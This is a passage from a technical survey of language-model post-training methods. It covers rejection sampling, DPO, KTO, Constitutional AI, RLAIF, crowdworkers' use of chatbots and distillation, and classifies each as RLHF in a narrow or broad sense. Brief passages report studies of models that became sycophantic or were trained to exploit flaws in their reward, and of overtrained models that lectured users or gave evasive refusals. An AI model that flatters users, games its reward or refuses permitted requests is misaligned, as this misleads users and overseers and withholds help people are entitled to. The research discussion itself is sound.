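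*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the remaining differences matter. It compared GRPO and PPO with RAFT, which generates several responses per prompt, keeps the best, fine-tunes on them and repeats. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, so the reward involved no human judgement. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

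| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT with importance weights and clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but the variety of its responses fell quickly and GRPO overtook it. In the idealised example, repeated filtering left the two good responses in their original proportions. But a real run has only a few samples per prompt, four in this study. A good response with a probability of 0.375 will be missing from about 15% of groups of four, and when it is missing, training lowers its probability.

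Xiong and colleagues call RAFT "arguably the most basic RL algorithm" for this kind of training, while *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes fine-tuning on accepted samples as "ordinary offline likelihood training". Each description fits the procedure it refers to. Xiong and colleagues sampled again from the improved model at every iteration, whereas the 2026 experiment drew eight responses per prompt from a frozen model and trained on the first that passed a check. That single round did not help, and the test score of the larger of its two models fell from 0.237 to 0.211.

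### Rejection sampling with a reward model

FeedME required a person to rate every candidate sample. In rejection sampling, the filter is usually a reward model but can also be a program, so a developer can generate many more candidates. The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where researchers draw from a distribution that is easy to sample and discard some draws so that the rest follow one that is harder to sample.

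Lambert lists several models trained this way, including WebGPT (OpenAI's model for answering questions by searching the web) and Meta's Llama 2 chat models from 2023. The method is still widely used but poorly documented. Developers typically generate 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, with enough randomness that the responses differ, and some add responses from other models.

Developers also have to decide how to select which responses to train on. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the highest-scoring response to each prompt keeps all five prompts in the training set. Taking the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to the third prompt, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and none to the fifth, where the best score is 0.6. The second method tends to favour easy prompts. It also compares scores across prompts, which is risky because the Bradley–Terry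 loss trains a reward model only on differences between responses to the same prompt.

Best-of-$n$ sampling makes the same selection among $n$ responses each time a user sends a prompt, but without fine-tuning the policy. If the scores come from a reward model fitted to human preferences, human feedback affects which response the user sees but not the policy's weights, so this is not RLHF in either sense. Rejection sampling does change the weights, because it trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring responses.

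A graded reward also makes selection much more selective than FeedME's filter. With the earlier scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 0.2, best-of-$n$ selects the second response whenever it appears among the $n$ candidates, which happens with probability $1 - 0.7^n$. This is 0.76 for $n = 4$ and 0.97 for $n = 10$, which is about the probability the KL-penalised optimum gives that response. However, best-of-$n$ depends only on the order of the scores, while the KL-penalised optimum also depends on the gaps between them. If the second response scored only 1.01, best-of-10 would still choose it 97% of the time, but the KL-penalised optimum would give it a probability of only 0.40.

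Rejection sampling is RLHF in the broad sense when the reward model learned from people's rankings, because the reward model then carries those judgements into the choice of training examples. It falls outside the narrow sense only because of the optimiser, so errors in the reward model can still do harm. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested this on models deliberately given various faults. Rejection sampling with an independently trained reward model systematically increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Among models trained to exploit flaws in their reward, it reduced the fault in 13 of 20 runs, which is too close to an even split to rule out chance. The paper recommends auditing rejection sampling as a step that can change a model's alignment as well as its abilities.

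Many current recipes replace the reward model with a program. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) describe filtering attempts with software tests as standard for training coding agents. They also had a language model judge each step of the failed attempts, and trained only on the steps it judged sound. Discarding failed attempts raised the share of problems solved by 2.4 percentage points, and filtering them by step raised it by 3.7. Step-level filtering gives a supervised method some of the step-by-step credit assignment that the forum critics found missing, although the judgements come from a model.

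In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains agents for weather reporting, an attempt is eligible for fine-tuning only if it gets full marks from an answer checker and uses the required tool. The filter then keeps at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Researchers chose these preferences, which shape what the model learns, but nobody judged the attempts themselves. Like FeedME, the procedure generates outputs, scores them, selects the best and trains the model to imitate them, but it does not use labellers' ratings. It therefore contains no human feedback and is not RLHF even in the broad sense.

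## Training directly on preference labels: DPO and its relatives

RLHF in the narrow sense trains a reward model and then a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a developer can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference labels. The case for still calling this method RLHF depends on a proof that, under several assumptions, it reaches the same policy as RLHF in the narrow sense.

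### Deriving the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. The ideal policy for this objective, with its normalising constant written out, is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

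$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why no policy does better, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as one KL divergence, a step that *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives in simplified form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

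Calculating $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the first formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. Now put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho$ for a response's log-ratio, $\log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. The ordinary reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy:

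$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

Here $\rho_w$ belongs to the chosen response and $\rho_l$ to the rejected one.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. Multiplying the log-ratios by $\beta$ gives "implicit rewards" of 0.2 and −0.1. Their difference is 0.3, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$ and the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$. At the start of training, both log-ratios are 0, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

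The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, pairs already ordered correctly by a wide margin get little weight, but the weight is also multiplied by $\beta$, so here it is $0.1 \times 0.426 \approx 0.043$. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

When labellers disagree, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal compromise. If 60% of labellers prefer one response and $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the two responses' log-ratios differ by $\log(0.6/0.4)/0.1 \approx 4.05$, the same shift as in the ideal RLHF policy.

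The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a loss of 0.554, even though the chosen response has become less likely than before training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites earlier empirical reports of this effect.

### Is DPO a form of RLHF?

The argument for counting DPO as RLHF is that it pursues the same objective with the same human labels. Its log-ratios also serve as a kind of reward, and the paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Kaufmann and colleagues describe direct optimisation as RLHF without reward learning. *OffSeeker* (2026) goes further and calls DPO an "offline RL method".

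The argument against counting DPO as RLHF is that it has no separate reward model and the policy generates nothing during training, which puts it outside Casper and colleagues' definition. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, also call it "RL-free".

The two methods share an objective, but the narrow sense of RLHF depends on how a method optimizes it. In DPO, people evaluate outputs, usually from a predecessor of the policy, and the loss uses their labels directly to update the policy's weights. The policy never receives a reward for new outputs it generates during training, so DPO on human labels is RLHF only in the broad sense.

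The word "offline" has two meanings here. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses "offline RLHF" for any procedure that collects labels before fitting the reward model, and counts InstructGPT as an example. In comparisons with DPO, "offline" usually means that the policy trains on a fixed set of responses instead of generating new ones. Standard DPO is offline in both senses. InstructGPT is offline only in the first, because its policy generated new responses during the PPO stage.

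### What the equivalence proof assumes

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Standard RLHF does too, so if the assumption is wrong, it affects both methods. Two other assumptions matter more to the comparison.

The first assumption is that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise derives the DPO formula by optimising over the whole space of policies. A real model has a finite number of parameters, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

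Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO lowers the average reward. There are three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best response. At the start, $\theta = 0$, so the probabilities are equal and the average reward is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO with $\beta = 1$ moves $\theta$ close to 1 to match the difference of 1 between their rewards. The probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls to about 1.85.

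This happens even with unlimited labels from people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In RLHF, a reward model with enough data on every pair would score the second response highest, and reinforcement learning would then lower $\theta$. The average true reward could not fall, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option.

The example is tiny, but language models, even with billions of parameters, also have vastly more possible responses than parameters. Gopalan and colleagues' AuxDPO adds extra variables to the DPO loss to compensate. It consistently beat DPO at matching held-out human preferences, which suggests that the problem makes DPO perform worse in practice.

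The second assumption, called coverage, is that the comparisons include enough of the responses the policy might give. Suppose responses A, B and C start out equally likely, 60% of labellers prefer A to B, and nobody has judged C. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A is about 58 times as likely as B, whether C has a probability of 0.3% or 99%. In RLHF, the ideal policy gives C a probability of at most about one half, as long as the reward model scores C no higher than A. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Song and others that DPO needs wider coverage than online RLHF because, without it, DPO cannot keep the policy near the reference model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also finds, in theory, that offline DPO needs more samples than DPO trained on the policy's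 own responses.

RLHF's advantage in this example comes from the limit on C's reward. If the reward model could give C any score, RLHF could also shift the policy to C. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that the two methods have the same solutions, whatever the coverage, if the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy and optimisation is perfect.

In practice, reward models and policies are rarely matched this closely. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on which of the two models cannot represent the truth. They also construct a case with a sparse true reward where RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO.

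### Offline and online training on the same labels

DPO did better than PPO in the first experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. But the results give little evidence of why DPO did better, because the two training runs differed in several ways, including the loss, the use of a reward model and the source of the training text.

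Swamy and colleagues changed only the training text between their offline and online runs. Every run used the same human comparisons, the same starting supervised model, and the DPO loss with the same settings. The offline runs trained on the labelled pairs. For the online runs, the researchers fitted a reward model to those pairs. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair.

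With GPT-4o as the judge, the online runs' win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant across different amounts of preference data. The runs took the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the gap. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

That is puzzling, because nobody judged the new summaries, and the reward model learned people's preferences only from labels that the offline runs also used. Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited set of labels may therefore be enough to learn a simple standard for judging, and online training then only has to find a policy that does well by that standard. Offline training has to learn how to write good summaries directly from the same labels.

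They tested this by making judging no easier than writing. Online training added at most about one point when the summaries were only two words long. It added nothing when the score was word overlap with a reference summary, so that scoring required knowing the answer. In the ordinary task, nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the benefit of online training does not seem to come simply from having more samples. GPT-4o supplied the labels for the two-word test, and all the experiments involved summarisation. The explanation is therefore plausible but not established for chatbots in general.

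Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO, and that a separate preference model was more accurate on newly generated responses than DPO's implicit one. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a variant of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points with 1.5-billion-parameter models, while none of 20 DPO variants beat the original. That study also found that the ranking of methods can reverse as models grow, so a gap at one size doesn't reliably predict the gap at another.

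These results show that the distinction between narrow and broad RLHF has some practical importance, since the same human labels can produce noticeably different policies. Online DPO is close to the boundary because it has a reward model fitted to human judgements and trains on the policy's own samples. In Swamy and colleagues' version, though, the policy generates those samples once per round, much as in rejection sampling. A version that drew new samples for every batch would differ from narrow RLHF mainly in its loss function.

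### KTO: learning from good and bad marks

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs only a mark on each response that says whether it is good or bad. Its name refers to the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. If $\rho$ is again a response's log-ratio and $z_0$ is the reference point, the basic loss is:

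$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is good} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if the response is bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point, $z_0$, is an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. With the earlier log-ratios of +2 and −1, $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0.5$, the good response is 1.5 above the reference point and the bad one is 1.5 below it, so both have a loss of about 0.463. The full version can also weight good and bad marks differently, which helps when one kind is scarce.

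KTO matched or beat DPO in tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

Ethayarajh and colleagues derived most of the marks in these experiments from preference pairs, labelling each chosen response good and each rejected one bad. They acknowledge that this is naive, since a labeller who rejects the worse of two excellent answers has not called it bad. The comparisons were human feedback, but the marks on individual responses came from a rule. That rule is unnecessary where people mark responses individually.

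KTO can't be classified as RLHF on the grounds that the two share an objective, because KTO maximises a model of how people value an output. Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer response A to response B, but the reference model is 100 times as likely to write B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best DPO policy multiplies A's relative probability by about 58, so B remains more likely under both this policy and the ideal RLHF policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that a KTO update, with equal weights on good and bad marks, keeps pushing the policy towards the majority's choice. KTO still counts as RLHF in the broad sense when people supply the judgements, because that sense does not require a particular objective.

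The same paper includes a method that uses PPO's loss but doesn't meet the narrow definition. The researchers gave each preferred response a reward of +1 and each rejected one −1, then applied the loss to this fixed data, with no learned reward model and no new samples. The method performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest. The researchers admit that calling it PPO is "somewhat imprecise". A developer could therefore say that it used PPO on human preferences without having done narrow RLHF.

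### Pretraining on scored text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) moved preferences into the first stage of training. Its most successful method, conditional training, scores each sentence or line of the training text and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to predict both the text and the markers. To generate text, the researchers prompt the model with the "good" marker. The model can therefore learn from bad text, which filtering would remove, without imitating it by default.

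The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In the toxicity experiment, the average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training. Conditional training from the start also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same markers. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), later researchers got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the pretraining data.

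Korbak and colleagues call this "pretraining with human feedback", but their experiments are not RLHF in either sense. No person rated the model's outputs. Automated tools scored existing web text and code instead: a classifier for toxicity, a detector for personal information, and a program that checked whether Python code followed a style guide. The toxicity classifier had been trained on a dataset of online comments, so any human judgements behind its scores were about what other people had written.

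The markers can also be based on human feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a fine-tuning version on preference datasets, putting a marker before each response to show whether it was desirable. When the preferences come from people who compared model outputs, this version is RLHF in the broad sense, although the training technique is almost the same as with markers from other sources. In their tests it did worse than DPO, and significantly worse for models with 13 billion parameters or more.

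### Training on written critiques

Suppose a reviewer writes that a model's draft answer about a medicine gives the right dose but omits the warning about alcohol. The model rewrites the draft with this critique in its prompt, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the new version. Casper and colleagues describe such methods as using a language model to generate good demonstrations from people's written feedback, and exclude them from their definition of RLHF.

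The critique is clearly human feedback, since a person evaluated the model's draft. It may also be an instruction, if it says what to add. But its text is not part of the loss. It affects the weights only through the revision, and the model may misread the critique or introduce a new error while following it. The method is RLHF in the broad sense, because the reviewer's judgement determines what the revision is meant to achieve, but that judgement affects the weights less directly than in DPO. If the reviewer also reads the revisions and approves the good ones, the method becomes filtered fine-tuning in which a person has directly judged every target.

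Casper and colleagues point out that imprecise wording and cultural differences make critiques hard to turn into a reward. Kaufmann and colleagues mention research that instead converts other human feedback into sentences and fine-tunes a model on them.

| Method | Source | Object | Content | Route | Optimiser | RLHF? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human labels | person | outputs of a predecessor or another model | evaluates | directly through the loss | preference loss on fixed pairs | broad sense |
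| Online DPO with a reward model | person | outputs of a predecessor or another model | evaluates | reward model | preference loss on the policy's own samples | broad sense, close to narrow |
| KTO on human marks | person | outputs of a predecessor or another model | evaluates | directly through the loss | loss on fixed, separately marked responses | broad sense |
| Conditional pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues ran it | classifier or program | existing text and code | evaluates | markers in the training text | next-token prediction | neither |
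| Fine-tuning on revisions after a critique | person | the model's draft | evaluates, and may instruct | a revision that the model writes | supervised fine-tuning | broad sense, loosely |

The first row applies only when people supply the labels. *OffSeeker* used the same DPO loss on about 21,000 pairs, but a language model, rather than people, scored the responses.

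## AI labels and teacher models: when a model stands in for the person

Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss depends on who supplied the preference labels, so a developer can have a language model choose between two responses and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Some labels that developers buy as human also come from a chatbot the annotator asked. Developers can also do without preference labels by training one model on what another writes. People contribute to all of these methods, but it is hard to decide when their contribution still counts as feedback.

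### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to make an assistant harmless without any human labels identifying harmful outputs. Instead, they had a language model apply a "constitution", a short list of principles written by people.

Their first phase used supervised fine-tuning. The researchers began with a model trained by RLHF on judgements of helpfulness alone, so it would help with almost anything. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. One prompt was a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the same model to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and to rewrite it. In its revision, the model called the idea an invasion of privacy and advised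 against it. Each prompt went through four rounds of criticism and revision. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Large models did about as well when told to revise without writing a critique first. No person had to read the draft, unlike in training on human critiques.

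In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained one with no fine-tuning, saw the conversation, a random principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the preference label. If $p$ is the probability for A and $\Delta$ is A's reward minus B's, the loss for the pair is:

$$L = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

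This loss is lowest when $\Delta = \log[p/(1-p)]$, so a label of 0.7 gives a target reward gap of about 0.85. A label of 1 would keep pushing the gap wider. Bai and colleagues also tried having a helpful RLHF model reason in writing before it chose, but its labels were then close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, which caps the target gap at about 0.41.

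Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so about 43% of the comparisons were human. They then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Only the helpfulness signal meets the narrow definition of RLHF, because a model made every harmlessness judgement.

People still influenced the harmlessness signal by writing the principles and worked examples in the feedback model's prompt. They also noticed that overtrained models lectured users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", and tried rewriting some principles to discourage this. Those edits were based on human judgement of the model's outputs, but they changed the objective only through rules that a model then applied to many thousands of pairs.

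Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it seems, because Anthropic changed its instructions to workers. When collecting the human labels, it asked only which response was more harmless, and many workers chose evasive refusals. For the final comparison, it told evaluators to prefer an answer that engaged with the request over an equally harmless evasion. The human labels reflected the earlier instructions, while the principles used to produce the AI labels could be written with the later ones in mind.

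### RLAIF without a constitution

The same paper introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF), and Lambert recalls that readers were at first unsure how it related to Constitutional AI. RLAIF is the general idea of having a model supply the feedback. Constitutional AI is one method that uses it, together with written principles, self-revision and human labels for helpfulness. A developer can do RLAIF without a constitution by asking a model which of two responses is better.

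In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared training on human labels with training on AI labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done. Using existing human preference datasets, they trained one reward model on the original labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large. They then trained a policy, the smallest PaLM 2, against each reward model with a version of REINFORCE. The AI labeller tended to favour a response because of its position, so the researchers had it judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, if it gave a response a probability of 0.8 when that response came first and 0.4 when it came second, the label was 0.6.

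Human raters then compared the finished policies:

| Comparison | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the SFT model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the SFT model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

On the task of giving harmless answers, raters judged 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model.

These results come from small policies and 2023 models, and policies with equal win rates can still behave differently. The researchers noticed that some RLHF summaries invented plausible details and some RLAIF summaries had run-on sentences, though a blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference. On summaries, the AI labeller agreed with human preferences 78% of the time, which the researchers compared with earlier estimates that people agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The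 78% is probably inflated, because they had kept only the comparisons where the human annotator was confident. Agreement was lower for helpfulness (69%) and harmlessness (72%).

Policies improved even when the labeller was not very accurate. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, but raters preferred the policy trained on its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time.

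Lee and colleagues also tested a version without a reward model, in which the labeller scores each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each one. Raters preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model and a labeller of the same size. On helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the model improved by learning from its own scores.

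AI labels also spread through datasets. Lambert writes that UltraFeedback was the first prominent preference dataset with synthetic labels, and that it set off the wave of research on DPO. The "preferences" in a paper on DPO may therefore come from a model rather than from people.

### Cost, noise and bias

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. The gap has grown since. By Lambert's figures for 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. That is more than a hundred times the price of a label from a leading model, which costs less than a cent.

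Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic preference data is low-noise and high-bias. If each annotator independently picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, a majority vote of nine annotators is right about 90% of the time. But if an AI judge always prefers the longer response, asking it nine times gives the same wrong answer whenever the longer response is worse. Training a reward model on more of that judge's labels would teach it the same mistake more precisely.

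Human labels are only relatively "low-bias", though. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers consistently favoured summaries copied from the source, and adding more votes would not remove that bias.

*ABC-Align* (2026) makes the same argument about AI labels and concludes that removing the bias takes some outside data that does not share it. The basic method, prediction-powered inference, uses a small sample labelled by both people and the model. If $\hat{Z}$ is the AI label and $Z$ the human one, each equal to 1 when the first response wins, then the estimate of how often people would prefer the first response is:

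$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{Z}_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Z_i - \hat{Z}_i\big)$$

The first average covers the $N$ pairs that only the model labelled, and the second covers the $n$ pairs that both labelled. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer response in 72% of 100,000 pairs. In a separate sample of 1,000 pairs, the judge prefers the longer response 70% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The correction is −15 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 57%. Only about 1% of the pairs have human labels, but those labels determine the size of the correction, so their share of the dataset is a poor measure of their influence.

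*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that correcting AI labels in a similar way trains better models than mixing them with human labels. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues got no better results from combining the two than from human labels alone. However, *ABC-Align* cites a proof that no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

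Another way to combine human and AI labels is to choose which pairs go to people. Lambert reports that early studies, which tested mainly chat, found AI labels could replace human ones completely. Later work, using wider tests that included reasoning, got the best results by sending a set of difficult items to people and the rest to a model. Each label in such a dataset has a clear source, so a developer could report how many labels came from people and which kinds of item people labelled.

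Companies still buy human preference data. Lambert says the industry treats it as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies often find that synthetic labels do about as well. He thinks it is still an open question whether human data gives finer control over real products.

### Labels that are human in name only

A developer that pays for human judgements may receive a model's output instead. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against records of the workers' typing and pasting. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The sample had only 46 summaries, so the estimate is very uncertain.

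*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on a different platform, Prolific, estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when nobody told them not to. Asking workers directly not to use one, and showing the text as an image so that they could not copy it, cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Self-reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers whom the strictest checks identified as users admitted it.

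The synthetic summaries in that study kept more of the important keywords than the human ones, but they were also much more alike. That similarity may not matter much to a developer who wants good demonstrations, but it removes the variation needed to learn how people write or what they disagree about.

Later measurements vary greatly with the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones in mid-2025. They suspected language-model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they relied on signs such as pasted text and could not be certain. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, and 44 said they had seen responses written by a model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some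 of the others may have missed it.

All four studies concern written text, so they are better evidence about demonstrations and written comments than about preference labels. A worker who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on it may leave almost nothing to detect. Two reports give more direct evidence that workers use AI in commercial training work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) adds that they had used it on evaluation tasks, and that the project's rules forbid ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. Neither report shows how common the practice is.

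A minority of AI labels can change what a reward model learns. Suppose 55% of people prefer response A to response B, but 30% of the annotators paste in the answer of a chatbot that always picks B. A's share of the labels falls to $0.7 \times 0.55 = 38.5\%$, and the reward model learns that people prefer B. The chatbot's labels outweigh those from the larger group because they all favour B, while people's own labels are split almost evenly.

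These labels come from the chatbot, even if they were billed as human work. But an annotator can also use a chatbot without handing over the judgement, for example to translate a word or look up a drug before making up their own mind. Veselovsky and colleagues raise the same problem for text when they ask whether writing done with a spellchecker is synthetic.

Developers can also openly give annotators help from AI. Bai and colleagues use the term "scaling supervision" for using AI to help people supervise other AI more efficiently. Suppose an annotator has to choose between two long programs, and a critic model flags that the first one crashes on empty input. If the annotator runs the program, confirms the crash and chooses the second, the annotator has made the judgement using evidence from the critic. If the annotator trusts the critic without checking, the label is closer to an AI label,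 even though a person submitted it.

A developer could test whether annotators' labels reflect their own judgement or the critic's by giving them false reports about sound programs. If the annotators reject 95 of 100 such programs, their labels mostly repeat the critic's opinion, but if they reject only 5, the labels are their own. The labels count as the annotators' own if their assessment can change the label, even when that assessment is wrong.

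### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the behaviour of a teacher model, which earlier human feedback may have shaped. In the simplest form, developers use SFT to train the student on answers the teacher wrote. A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so the student learns that "case" would also have been a good choice where the teacher wrote "stroke".

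Both forms train the student on text that the student did not write. On-policy distillation instead has the student write the response and the teacher assess each token. In the implementation Lambert describes, a token $y_t$ earns:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student wrote a token it had given a probability of 0.1, and the teacher gives that token 0.4, the token gets a score of about +1.39 and becomes more likely. A token with a probability of 0.3 under the student and 0.05 under the teacher gets a score of −1.79. The student gets a score for every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one for the whole response.

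Besides DeepSeek V4, Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5 among the models that used newer forms of distillation. When there are several teachers, the developer weights each one according to the prompt, so a mathematics specialist might score the mathematical answers. The teacher can also be the same model given extra information. To train its coding model Composer 2.5, Cursor had a model check attempts against a list of common bugs and insert a hint where it found a bug. Cursor then trained Composer so that its probabilities without the hint moved closer to those it gave with the hint.

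On-policy distillation has a close mathematical connection to RLHF. Suppose a teacher has reached the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective, with a reward $r$ fitted to human labels. The identity behind the DPO formula can then be rearranged as:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \beta \log Z(x) - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

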